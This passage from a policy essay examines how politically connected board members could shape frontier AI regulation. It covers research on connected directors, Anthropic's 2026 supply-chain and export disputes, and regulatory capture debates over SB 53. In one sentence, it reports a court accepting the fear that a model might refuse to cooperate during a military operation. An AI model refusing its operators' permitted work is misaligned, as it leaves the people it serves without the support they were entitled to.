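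At Anthropic, the most important person to convince may be Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board and also oversees Cuéllar's work with governments.

The board may approve a total budget for political spending and let executives choose the recipients, or it may vote on large donations itself. A politically experienced director could tell colleagues which groups are effective and which donations would offend legislators whose votes the company needs. The director's own vote changes the result only when the board is closely divided, so their arguments before the vote will usually matter more.

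### Think tanks and charities

Some directors also help run research institutes or charities. They can suggest a topic to researchers, invite an official to an event or publish an article under the institute's name. Officials and journalists may pay more attention to an argument from a research institute than to the same argument from a company with money at stake.

Liddell is on the board of the Council on Foreign Relations, a large foreign policy institute. When Anthropic announced his appointment as a director, it listed this seat as part of his background and did not suggest that he uses it on the company's behalf. Cuéllar led another institute, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, until July 2026, and for about six months he was also an Anthropic trustee. The overlap gave him an opportunity to influence Carnegie's research, but it does not show that the research favoured Anthropic.

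Directors of a research institute do not usually control what its staff write, and researchers may resent a director who tries. If a director publishes an article on AI rules without disclosing that they also sit on an AI company's board, and a journalist later finds out, the article could damage both organisations and make legislators suspicious of the bill it supported.

### Suggestions for government posts

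A director can recommend a former colleague for a government job. The person making the appointment gets a candidate vouched for by someone they trust, and the company may later deal with an official who already understands its work. Presidential transitions offer the most opportunities, because a new administration has to fill thousands of posts quickly. Liddell has worked on transitions and would know how that process works, though this does not mean that he has recommended anyone on Anthropic's behalf.

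A regulatory post can matter as much as the law, particularly if its holder can write detailed rules, as the FRONTIER Act's proposed Under Secretary could. Recommending candidates for such posts is also the hardest form of influence to document, because people usually do it in private and administrations rarely explain who suggested a candidate.

Recommending someone for a government post may achieve nothing, since others will be recommending their own candidates and the Senate has to confirm the most senior appointees. A successful recommendation can also hurt the company, because the new official may have to recuse themselves from decisions that affect it or may treat it more strictly to avoid looking biased.

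### An invented example

The director, company and bill in this example are invented. A former senior White House official joins the board of a frontier AI developer 14 months after leaving office. The company supports a federal bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill is before a 21-member Senate committee. Ten members support it, nine oppose it and two are undecided, so it needs one more vote to go to the full Senate.

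In one quarter the director spends 40 hours on board work. She spends six of them (15%) lobbying and preparing to lobby, and the other 34 on ordinary duties such as reading accounts and attending meetings. During the quarter she does seven things that could affect the bill.

1. She maps the committee. For the company's policy staff, she lists the two undecided senators, the aides who advise them and the deadline for amendments. She recalls that one of the two senators dislikes rules that burden small firms. The company can now offer that senator a suitable amendment before the deadline, instead of sending all 21 offices the same letter.

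2. She edits the position paper. The draft says that the company "supports the goals" of the bill. She changes this to an endorsement of the text and adds a proposal to exempt small developers, so the sponsor has a quotation to use and the undecided senator has a reason to vote yes. She could equally have narrowed the definition of an incident so that the company would rarely have to report one. The company could then still say that it supported the bill, while the bill did much less.

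3. She introduces the chief executive to a former colleague who still works in the White House and advises the president on legislation. If the meeting goes well, the administration may stay neutral instead of threatening a veto, and senators from the president's party would find it easier to vote for the bill. If the colleague is about to leave, or has little influence over AI policy, nothing changes.

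4. She phones the chief of staff of the senator who worries about small firms. In the first call she asks what the senator would need in order to support the bill. In the second, a week later, she confirms that the company accepts the exemption. Of the seven acts, this one has the most direct connection to the missing vote. The senator might have supported the amended bill anyway, because the sponsor could have made the same offer.

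5. She writes an op-ed through a think tank on whose board she sits, arguing that incident reports would help the government notice dangerous failures early. The article is unlikely to change a senator's mind by itself. It could help the other undecided senator explain a yes vote to sceptical constituents, provided that readers do not feel misled about who the author works for.

6. She recommends a former aide for a post at the agency that would enforce the law. This has no effect on the committee vote. If the bill passes and the aide gets the job, the aide may help decide how much detail a safety plan needs and which failures companies have to report. If the bill fails, the aide will have no such rules to write.

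7. She votes to fund a campaign group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The money could help the bill's supporters keep their seats at the next election, which would matter if the bill had to start again in a new Congress. It is unlikely to affect this quarter's vote, unless an undecided senator sees the donation as a promise of help or as a threat. If every other director also votes yes, her own vote makes no difference.

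Suppose the committee then approves the bill by 11 votes to 10. The timing would not prove that the new director got it through. Her map, edits and phone calls all helped win the same senator's vote, but so did the work of the sponsor, the company's lobbyists and anyone else who wanted the bill to pass. To know how much she mattered, we would need to know what the senator would have done without her. The bill would still need to pass the full Senate and the House, and then get the president's signature.

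A well-connected lobbyist could have done most of this without joining the board. Only the vote on campaign funding requires a board seat, though the seat probably also helps the director get changes into the position paper and persuade officials that she has influence inside the company. All seven acts could serve the company's regulatory agenda, but US law would count only some of them as lobbying.

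The six hours may also detract from her other work. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Levy, Zur and Yoon report that accounting estimates that depend on management's judgement varied more at companies that appointed politically connected directors. They interpret this as a sign of weaker monitoring by the board. This evidence is indirect even for financial oversight, and it does not show whether such a board would check a developer's safety plans less carefully.

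## Whether connected directors change outcomes

Companies with politically connected directors tend to win more government contracts, and some researchers find that investors value the connections. Others link former officials on boards to missed meetings and lower profits. Most of this research measures things that are easy to count, such as contracts and share prices. It is much harder to study whether a director can help pass a safety law, and the existing findings provide only indirect evidence.

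### Share prices

Researchers can estimate a director's value to a company from how its share price moves when it announces the appointment. They subtract the change they would have expected, given how the rest of the market moved, from the actual change, and call the remainder an abnormal return. If a share rises 2% when they expected 1.5%, the abnormal return is 0.5%.

Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009) applied this method to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* They found positive abnormal returns when companies announced they were nominating a politically connected person to the board. Hu, Ma and Moe (2025), in *The Value of a Politically Connected Board Member*, cite this result among the evidence that political connections can benefit companies.

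Goldman and his co-authors also studied the 2000 presidential election. After George W. Bush won, companies whose boards had Republican connections rose in value and companies with Democratic connections fell. The election is better evidence than the appointments because the boards were already in place and a company's prospects could not have determined the result. But the price changes still show only what investors expected the connections to be worth, which may differ from what they were actually worth.

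*Do Outside Directors with Government Experience Create Value?* (Kang and Zhang, 2018), a much larger study, suggests the opposite. It examined 20,101 appointments of outside directors at US public companies from 1990 to 2007. When a company appointed someone who had worked in government, its stock had an average abnormal return of -0.56% over three days, a loss of $56 million for a company worth $10 billion. The loss largely disappeared at companies that sold a lot to the government or belonged to regulated industries.

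The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kang and Zhang counted any director with experience in a government agency, and found that these former officials harmed a company's value much less when they were also politically connected. Investors may welcome a director with useful contacts but doubt one who has spent a career in government and knows little about business.

Frontier AI developers probably have more in common with the regulated companies than with the average one. Anthropic, for example, depends on the government mainly for permission to sell its models to other customers. It gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

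### Government contracts

The evidence that connections help is strongest for contracts. *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov, 2024) covers public contracts in 27 countries from 2009 to 2017. Contracts were worth 31.3% more on average when the winning company had a former employee of the awarding government as a manager or director. Defence contracts were worth about 40% more when the company had former military personnel from the awarding country. The difference was 88% for high-ranking officers and 26% for lower-ranking ones.

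Successful contractors may simply attract more former officials, so the researchers also looked at what happened when a connected person died or retired. Their main findings held up. But the figures combine managers with directors, so they do not show the separate effect of connected directors.

US research finds a similar pattern. Ağca and Igan (2023) found that politically connected companies received larger federal contracts when defence spending surged. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013, cited in Cumming et al.) found that companies with boards connected to the winning party gained better access to federal contracts.

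Cumming and colleagues found that connections mattered much less in countries where governments worked well. A one-standard-deviation improvement in government effectiveness cut the gain in contract value from 63.4% to 9.2%. In developed countries, contracts won through connections also tended to reduce the company's value. The researchers think this is because companies put scarce resources into government work and missed better opportunities.

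### What connections are worth to lobbyists

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) provides some of the clearest evidence that clients pay for access itself. The study followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue those lobbyists brought in fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting, and larger when the senator had been more powerful.

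The design is persuasive because a senator's departure removes a lobbyist's contact without changing what the lobbyist knows about Congress. But about three-quarters of the revenue remained, so clients were also paying for something other than access to that senator. The study covers paid lobbyists, who earn fees from particular clients, and a director's influence would be harder to price in this way.

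Hu and colleagues matched records from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, with data on corporate boards to study directors who had worked both in government and as lobbyists. Companies with such a director spent less on lobbying, lobbied on fewer bills and faced fewer lawsuits. The researchers' explanation is that the director's expertise replaces some of the work of outside lobbyists.

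If the study's interpretation is right, a company's reported lobbying could fall while its influence stayed the same or grew. Someone looking only at the spending might conclude that the company had become less interested in politics. The study does not settle whether influence grew, because lobbying on fewer bills doesn't show that the company won more of them.

Hu and colleagues also found that left-leaning companies were as likely to appoint right-leaning former lobbyists as right-leaning companies were to appoint left-leaning ones. This makes Anthropic's choice of a former Trump official less surprising, even though it employs several people who worked for the Biden administration. But the study covered only former lobbyists, and none of the accounts of Liddell's career cited here mentions that he worked as one.

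### Charities that share directors with companies

A company's directors can also affect lobbying by other organisations. Ahn, Houston and Kim (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, linked US charities' tax filings to lobbying records and data on corporate boards from 1999 to 2017. Charities that shared a director with a company spent more lobbying on issues that mattered to the company's industry.

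The main example is the American Museum of Natural History. The publisher Earl Graves Sr. was a trustee of the museum and an independent director of AMR, the company that owned American Airlines. In 2004 the museum was one of the top five lobbying clients on aerospace, alongside companies such as Boeing. It stopped lobbying on aerospace after Graves left AMR's board at the start of 2008.

Some directors may join charities that already share their political interests. To allow for this, the study compared the same company and charity over time. It found that the charity's lobbying on the company's issues fell after the shared director left, and that the effect was strongest when the director left both boards.

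Ahn and colleagues think the lobbying usually arises because a charity needs money and a company benefits from support in Washington, so the directors may not have asked for anything. Connected charities received more grants and donations, and the companies won more government contracts. The charities spent little on lobbying compared with the companies.

Many think tanks are charities too, so a developer that shares a director with one might benefit similarly. The study offers only limited support for this, because the researchers measured lobbying, not what institutes publish.

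### Missed meetings and unwelcome connections

Former officials may have less time for board work than companies expect. Kang and Zhang found that directors with government experience were more likely to miss board meetings, especially if they sat on several boards or had social ties to the chief executive. They mention Elaine Chao, who served on six boards before becoming George W. Bush's labour secretary. Companies with former officials on their boards also had lower returns on assets, and investors reacted worse to their mergers.

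Absence could matter a lot on a small committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Liddell and Narasimhan, so if one misses a meeting, nobody is there to question the other's judgement. There is no public evidence that either has missed one.

Directors who attend board meetings may still supervise poorly. Shin, Hyun and colleagues (2018) studied South Korean business groups in *The effects of politically connected outside directors on firm performance*. They found that companies with more connected directors had better operating results and lower risk, but also showed signs of weak monitoring. Levy, Zur and Yoon found indirect evidence of weak monitoring in company accounts. Hu and colleagues are more optimistic, because large institutional investors bought more shares in companies that appointed former lobbyists. They suggest that the investors may have expected better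 supervision, but the investors may just have expected higher profits.

Political connections can also hurt a company. The companies with Democratic ties that lost value in 2000 had the same directors before and after the election. Cumming and colleagues cite other research in which connected companies opened subsidiaries where a politician wanted them or hired workers they did not need. A developer whose director is close to an administration might face similar pressure to support policies it would otherwise oppose.

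### Which companies appoint connected directors

Selection effects make all these comparisons harder to interpret, because companies do not choose directors at random. If profitable companies find it easier to recruit former ministers, companies with former ministers on their boards will perform better on average, even if the ministers contribute nothing.

Shin and colleagues found that larger and better-performing companies in South Korea were more likely to appoint connected directors the following year. Hillman's 2005 study found that US companies with former politicians on their boards performed better, particularly in heavily regulated industries. But successful companies may also have more to offer former politicians, so the better performance may have come before the appointments.

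Selection can also make connected directors look worse than they are, because companies in trouble want political help. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Levy, Zur and Yoon report that political risk reduces investment and employment, and that appointing a connected director softens both effects. Anyone who compared companies without accounting for that risk might blame the director for the lower investment. The reported increase in appointments was modest, at 7.7%. If that is a relative increase, a company's chance of appointing a connected director would rise from, say, 10% to about 10.8%.

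Comparing a company's lawsuits before and after it appoints a former lobbyist as a director can be misleading. Hu and colleagues found that companies were more likely to make such an appointment after a rise in litigation, and that litigation fell afterwards. But a company that normally faces ten lawsuits a year might face twenty in a bad year, appoint a former lobbyist, and face ten again the next year. The director would appear to have halved the number of lawsuits, although it might have returned to normal anyway.

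Hu and colleagues try to address this by using the average political ideology of a company's board to predict whether the company appoints a former lobbyist. The method works only if the board's ideology has no other effect on lobbying or lawsuits. That seems doubtful, since directors' politics could easily influence which bills a company cares about. Deaths, retirements and close elections allow more convincing tests because companies have less control over them.

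Former officials who get board seats are also not typical. Lester and colleagues (2008) studied which US officials became directors after leaving office, and found that experience and how recent their contacts were both affected who was chosen. The people companies choose may be unusually capable, in which case some of their success would have nothing to do with politics.

### Why these results may not apply to safety laws

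Winning a contract is different from passing a safety law. A contract usually needs one agency's approval, and the company that wins it gets the money. A safety law has to get through Congress, its benefits go to the public, and the company's competitors may spend heavily to stop it.

Share prices can even mislead researchers about whether a director succeeded. If a director persuaded Congress to require expensive outside audits, the company's shares might fall. A researcher who judged directors by share prices would then count a success for safety regulation as a failure.

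Much of the evidence on connections and regulation also concerns companies that avoided restrictions. Kang and Zhang found that antitrust authorities were less likely to challenge mergers by companies with former officials on their boards. Cumming and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Heitz, Wang and Wang which found that politically connected companies faced less environmental enforcement and lower penalties. Neither finding involves a company using its connections to obtain stricter rules for itself.

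Blocking a change may also be cheaper than making one. Ahn and colleagues cite an estimate that $212,000 of lobbying was enough to defeat a 1985 proposal to cut farm subsidies worth about $1 billion a year. The estimate is rough and covers only one proposal, and the subsidies already had powerful supporters. Still, a developer that wants a new law has the harder task, because opponents need to stop the bill at only one stage.

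An official who decides whether a company's safety plan is adequate has the kind of discretion that antitrust and environmental officials have, so connected directors may have more effect after a law passes than before. This is an inference from other industries. The same discretion could also help a company weaken a rule it had publicly supported.

To test directly whether connected directors change outcomes, researchers would need to compare similar bills and companies, with and without connected directors, and record what each company asked for before the vote. There are too few frontier developers and frontier safety laws for a reliable comparison. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the most detailed recent case, but it mostly concerns government action against the company.

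### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration began before Liddell joined its board. In *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, Albergotti (2026) traces it to May 2025 and disagreements over state AI regulation and the use of AI in law enforcement. He also reports a tense meeting in early December between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

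The Pentagon wanted AI contractors to permit "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic asked for explicit exceptions for surveillance of American citizens and for autonomous weapons. Defence officials said the exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal.

Liddell joined the board on February 13, 2026. Two weeks later, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation allows the Pentagon to keep a company's products out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Trump also ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. Hegseth issued the formal determination on March 3, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

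Some of Anthropic's most influential supporters stayed out of the dispute. Albergotti reports that Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Another investor said that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. A company may sometimes want its well-connected supporters, possibly including directors, to keep quiet.

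Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled for the company on one of the laws. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

In the second case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on September 25, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The government did not have to show that Anthropic had acted with hostile intent.

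### The June export restrictions

A second dispute began when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days later Jassy raised concerns with the White House about users bypassing the model's safeguards. A person familiar with the discussions said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

Senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei had several tense calls with the administration, including with Bessent and Cairncross. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for everyone.

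Amodei could speak directly to some of the most senior people in the government, but they imposed the restrictions anyway because they were not convinced the model was secure.

That weekend Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order (Fortune, 2026). Tom Brown, the co-founder in charge of computing, then took a leading role in the talks and met Lutnick. According to people familiar with the negotiations, Amodei had taken a "hands-off role", which helped reduce friction (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic moves toward deal with U.S. to lift curbs on AI models*, 2026).

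On June 26, Lutnick allowed a limited group of US organisations to use Mythos 5. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

US officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. Lutnick said he was satisfied that "appropriate safeguards" were in place when he approved the limited release, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. This suggests that both the technical work and Brown's diplomacy mattered.

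OpenAI also came under pressure. On June 26, it limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. Paul Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency, had joined its board two years earlier. OpenAI still faced scrutiny with him on the board, though nobody outside the talks can know whether the terms would have been harsher without him.

### From September to the stock market listing

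By September, Brown had become Anthropic's main representative in Washington. He appeared with Lutnick at a G20 technology meeting and praised Trump's support for data centres, according to Mint's *Anthropic is back on Trump's 'right side' after Pentagon feud, Lutnick says*.

A day after Lutnick said the government trusted Anthropic, Michael, a top Pentagon official, posted that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. A company can have good relations with one department while suing another.

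Amodei's September 12 essay calling for regulation and slower development caused new trouble. Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. On September 15, Brown discussed AI safety risks with Lutnick and Michael in a virtual meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. A defence official said afterwards that the department's position on Anthropic had not changed.

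Amodei had dinner with Trump at the end of the month, two days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. Trump and Anthropic signed the voluntary White House accord that week, but it is not public whether the dinner affected the accord's terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling in October. Seventeen former senior national security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. They argued in a court filing that the Pentagon had made its decision first and supplied reasons later. Because their names and arguments are on the record, the public knows far more about their support than about anything a director may have said in private.

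The administration urged the court on November 18 to reject the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, with its models back on sale and part of its dispute with the Pentagon unresolved. The company raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record.

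After the listing, the Trust still elects a majority of the directors, four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### What is known about Liddell's part

Liddell joined Anthropic's board and has a seat on the safety committee. Bloomberg reported that when Anthropic announced his appointment, Daniela Amodei said he had spent his career "at the intersection of technology, public service, and governance". Her description suggests that Anthropic valued his time in government.

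The Straits Times and Mint name Brown as the person who repaired relations, and neither mentions Liddell. Liddell could still have advised Brown on how to approach the White House, or phoned a former colleague, without the public learning of it. Reporters learned about Amodei's calls in June only because officials described them anonymously.

The timing of these events doesn't show whether Liddell affected them. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation two weeks after Liddell joined the board, but the dispute was already under way, so blaming Liddell for it would be unfair. His presence on the board when Lutnick lifted the export restrictions is an equally weak reason to credit him with ending them. Without him, Anthropic might have faced the restrictions for just as long, or for longer.

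There is no similar company without a connected director to use as a comparison. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced the designation, but it also has different leaders, models and relations with the administration. With only one case, researchers cannot separate Liddell's influence from these differences.

Even if he helped lift the restrictions, that would not show that he could get a safety law through Congress. Lutnick could lift the restrictions once the rest of the administration agreed, but a federal safety law would normally need Trump's signature. Trump was still rejecting new rules in September, after Anthropic had repaired its relations with the Commerce Department.

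## When a company asks to be regulated: public interest, self-interest and capture

If a director helped a developer obtain the safety rules it supports, those rules might mainly benefit the company rather than the public. Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. Critics often accuse AI companies of it when those companies ask for rules. Some say the companies want strict rules that would keep out competitors, and others say they want weak rules that would change little.

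### Capture and mixed motives

The theory of capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. An essay in ProMarket argues that he overstated his case. Another economist, Sam Peltzman, takes the milder view that some rules improve health or safety on balance but still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

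*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. If a company lobbies successfully for a good law, its influence is not capture under this definition. The definition also covers rules that are too weak, whereas Stigler's followers worried mostly about rules that protect established companies.

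In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company could profit from a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule raises competitors' costs more, they have to charge higher prices or sell less, and the company can win their customers. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Critics suspected this motive when the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported federal tobacco regulation.

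In the same year, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* described how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly ones. His example is a law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because they can sell illegal alcohol while the bars are shut.

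In Yandle's account, the Baptists who support a rule on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profit from it are different people, but an AI company can have both motives. Its founders might want mandatory incident reports because they believe advanced AI could kill many people. The same reports might also reassure customers and prevent a careless competitor from causing an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. A company that profits from a rule may therefore be sincere about its reasons for supporting it, though the rule could still be a bad one.

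### Do safety laws protect the largest developers?

The argument that large developers use safety rules to keep out smaller competitors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Complying with safety rules has fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size.
2. Large developers can bear these costs more easily than small ones.
3. Large developers help write the rules.
4. Therefore, the rules will protect large developers from small ones.

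Frontier AI regulation plausibly imposes fixed costs. Under SB 53, a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Most of this work is the same whether the model has a million users or a hundred million. Peltzman saw similar costs in other industries. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many smaller banks closed after the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms.

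Large developers can bear such costs more easily than small ones, but this gives them an advantage only if small ones have to pay them too. SB 53's full duties apply to a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The revenue of affiliated companies counts towards the total, so a large company can't avoid the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

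A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. These duties don't apply to companies that train only smaller models.

Training a model above the compute threshold is also expensive, and a start-up that can raise a billion dollars for training can probably afford to write a safety plan. Wei and colleagues interviewed a think-tank economist who said that the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

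The premise that large developers help write the rules is partly true. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue exemption. The company had also influenced amendments to SB 1047, SB 53's vetoed predecessor. But three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. To address opponents' concerns, legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared mid-sized developers the heavier duties.

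Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because large developers could use their influence to bind themselves. To show capture of this kind, a critic would need evidence that they had used it against smaller companies. Anthropic's known contribution to SB 53, the exemption, protects start-ups, whatever the company's motive. Anthropic may have had its reputation in mind, since Amodei told KQED that it didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition" (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

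The protection may weaken over time. A fixed compute threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, and the federal FRONTIER Act would start from the same 10^26 operations. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change how SB 53 defines the companies it covers. If a large developer asked the state to lower the revenue threshold without giving a good safety reason, the capture argument would become much stronger.

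Regulation may also give a large developer an advantage over competitors its own size. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law. They would then have little new to do, while competitors would have to catch up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so complying probably took them less work than it would take a large competitor starting from nothing. But the public may also benefit if the law makes that competitor adopt a good practice.

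### A worked example

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year, and that one developer has annual revenue of $50 million while another has $50 billion. These figures are invented, but Anthropic is approaching the larger developer's revenue. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

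| | Developer with $50 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both must comply | $5 million, or 10% of revenue | $5 million, or 0.01% of revenue |
| The smaller developer is exempt | Nothing | $5 million, or 0.01% of revenue |

If both must comply, the burden on the smaller developer is 1,000 times as heavy relative to its revenue. The larger developer might be willing to pay $5 million to impose this cost on a promising competitor. With the exemption, the larger developer still pays $5 million but its competitor pays nothing, so the law no longer gives it that advantage.

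SB 53 falls between these two cases, because a small developer above the compute threshold still has some duties. If those duties cost $200,000 a year, that would be 0.4% of its revenue. This is 40 times the larger developer's share, but it's unlikely to decide whether the company survives. Many start-ups can also afford more than their revenue suggests, because they can use investors' money for compliance.

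Delays could cost a developer more than paperwork. The larger developer earns about $4.2 billion a month. If a rule postponed a new model by a month and the company lost 1% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $42 million, more than eight times its annual compliance bill. A law that required government approval before release could cause such a delay, but SB 53 does not, because a developer can publish the required information on the day it releases the model.

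### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. Jack Clark, whose post had prompted the remark, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

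Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. He also wrote that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company.

The exemption is the strongest part of this reply. The point about customers is weaker, because a company can want many customers while wanting few competitors, and the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are mostly not the ones that might train competing models.

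Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility for the state laws. Senator Wiener wrote SB 1047 before Anthropic gave it qualified support. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks repeated the charge of capture on a podcast in August 2026. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to a DMV, the state office that licenses drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints.

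Sacks's argument is stronger against an approval system than against SB 53. Suppose the leading developer gets its model approved in January, and a smaller company with an equally good model has to wait until June. The leader can spend those months signing up customers. An exemption for small models would not help the smaller company, because its model would be as capable as the leader's.

Kahn accepts that big companies find it easier to comply with rules, but argues that competition can survive regulation. San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000. Opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many AI developers could survive an approval system. But the example does show that the public can be better off with safety rules even if those rules somewhat favour large companies.

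Sacks, a venture capitalist, has interests of his own, since investors in AI start-ups may profit from lighter regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because the companies making them seem to benefit. Sacks could still be right, as could Amodei despite Anthropic's interests.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more general case against a central AI regulator. It argues that a regulator can be captured without corruption, and that groups outside the regulated industry can capture it too. AI could disrupt the work of lawyers, universities, health companies and other powerful groups, and they might press the regulator to protect them from it, whatever the frontier developers wanted.

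### Weak rules as a way to avoid strict ones

Other critics think developers want too little regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes much of the technology industry for fighting SB 1047 as hard as it could, although the bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, describes the regulation that big AI companies have proposed as "tantamount to self-regulation".

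A weak law can prevent a strict one in two ways. Legislators may think they have dealt with the problem and move on. A weak federal law can also override stronger state laws, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would do on some subjects.

SB 53 gives these critics some evidence. Besides raising the revenue threshold, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic earned $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company that cared only about money might break the law and pay a single fine, although repeated fines and bad publicity could deter it.

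A law like SB 53 can also be a first step. California's milder law didn't stop Illinois from going further with SB 315, but nobody knows whether California would have passed a stricter law if SB 53 had failed.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety work itself can help companies avoid binding rules. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing law and changing future law. A company might avoid data protection law by using encryption or artificially generated data that falls outside it. To influence future law, it might point to its own safety tests as evidence that voluntary standards are enough.

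Their main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. But they also call the science of testing "nascent". In 2024 Amodei gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI made a similar point to the US government in 2023. The companies then fund more research on testing, which makes their voluntary promises look more credible and a binding law look less urgent.

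Yew and Judge compare this arrangement to credit rating agencies, which had a reason to rate banks' bonds highly because the banks paid them. The comparison also applies to California's new audit laws if developers choose and pay their auditors. Yew and Judge don't claim that safety tests are useless or that companies run them in bad faith. They describe a risk but don't measure how often the tests have persuaded an official to accept a weaker rule.

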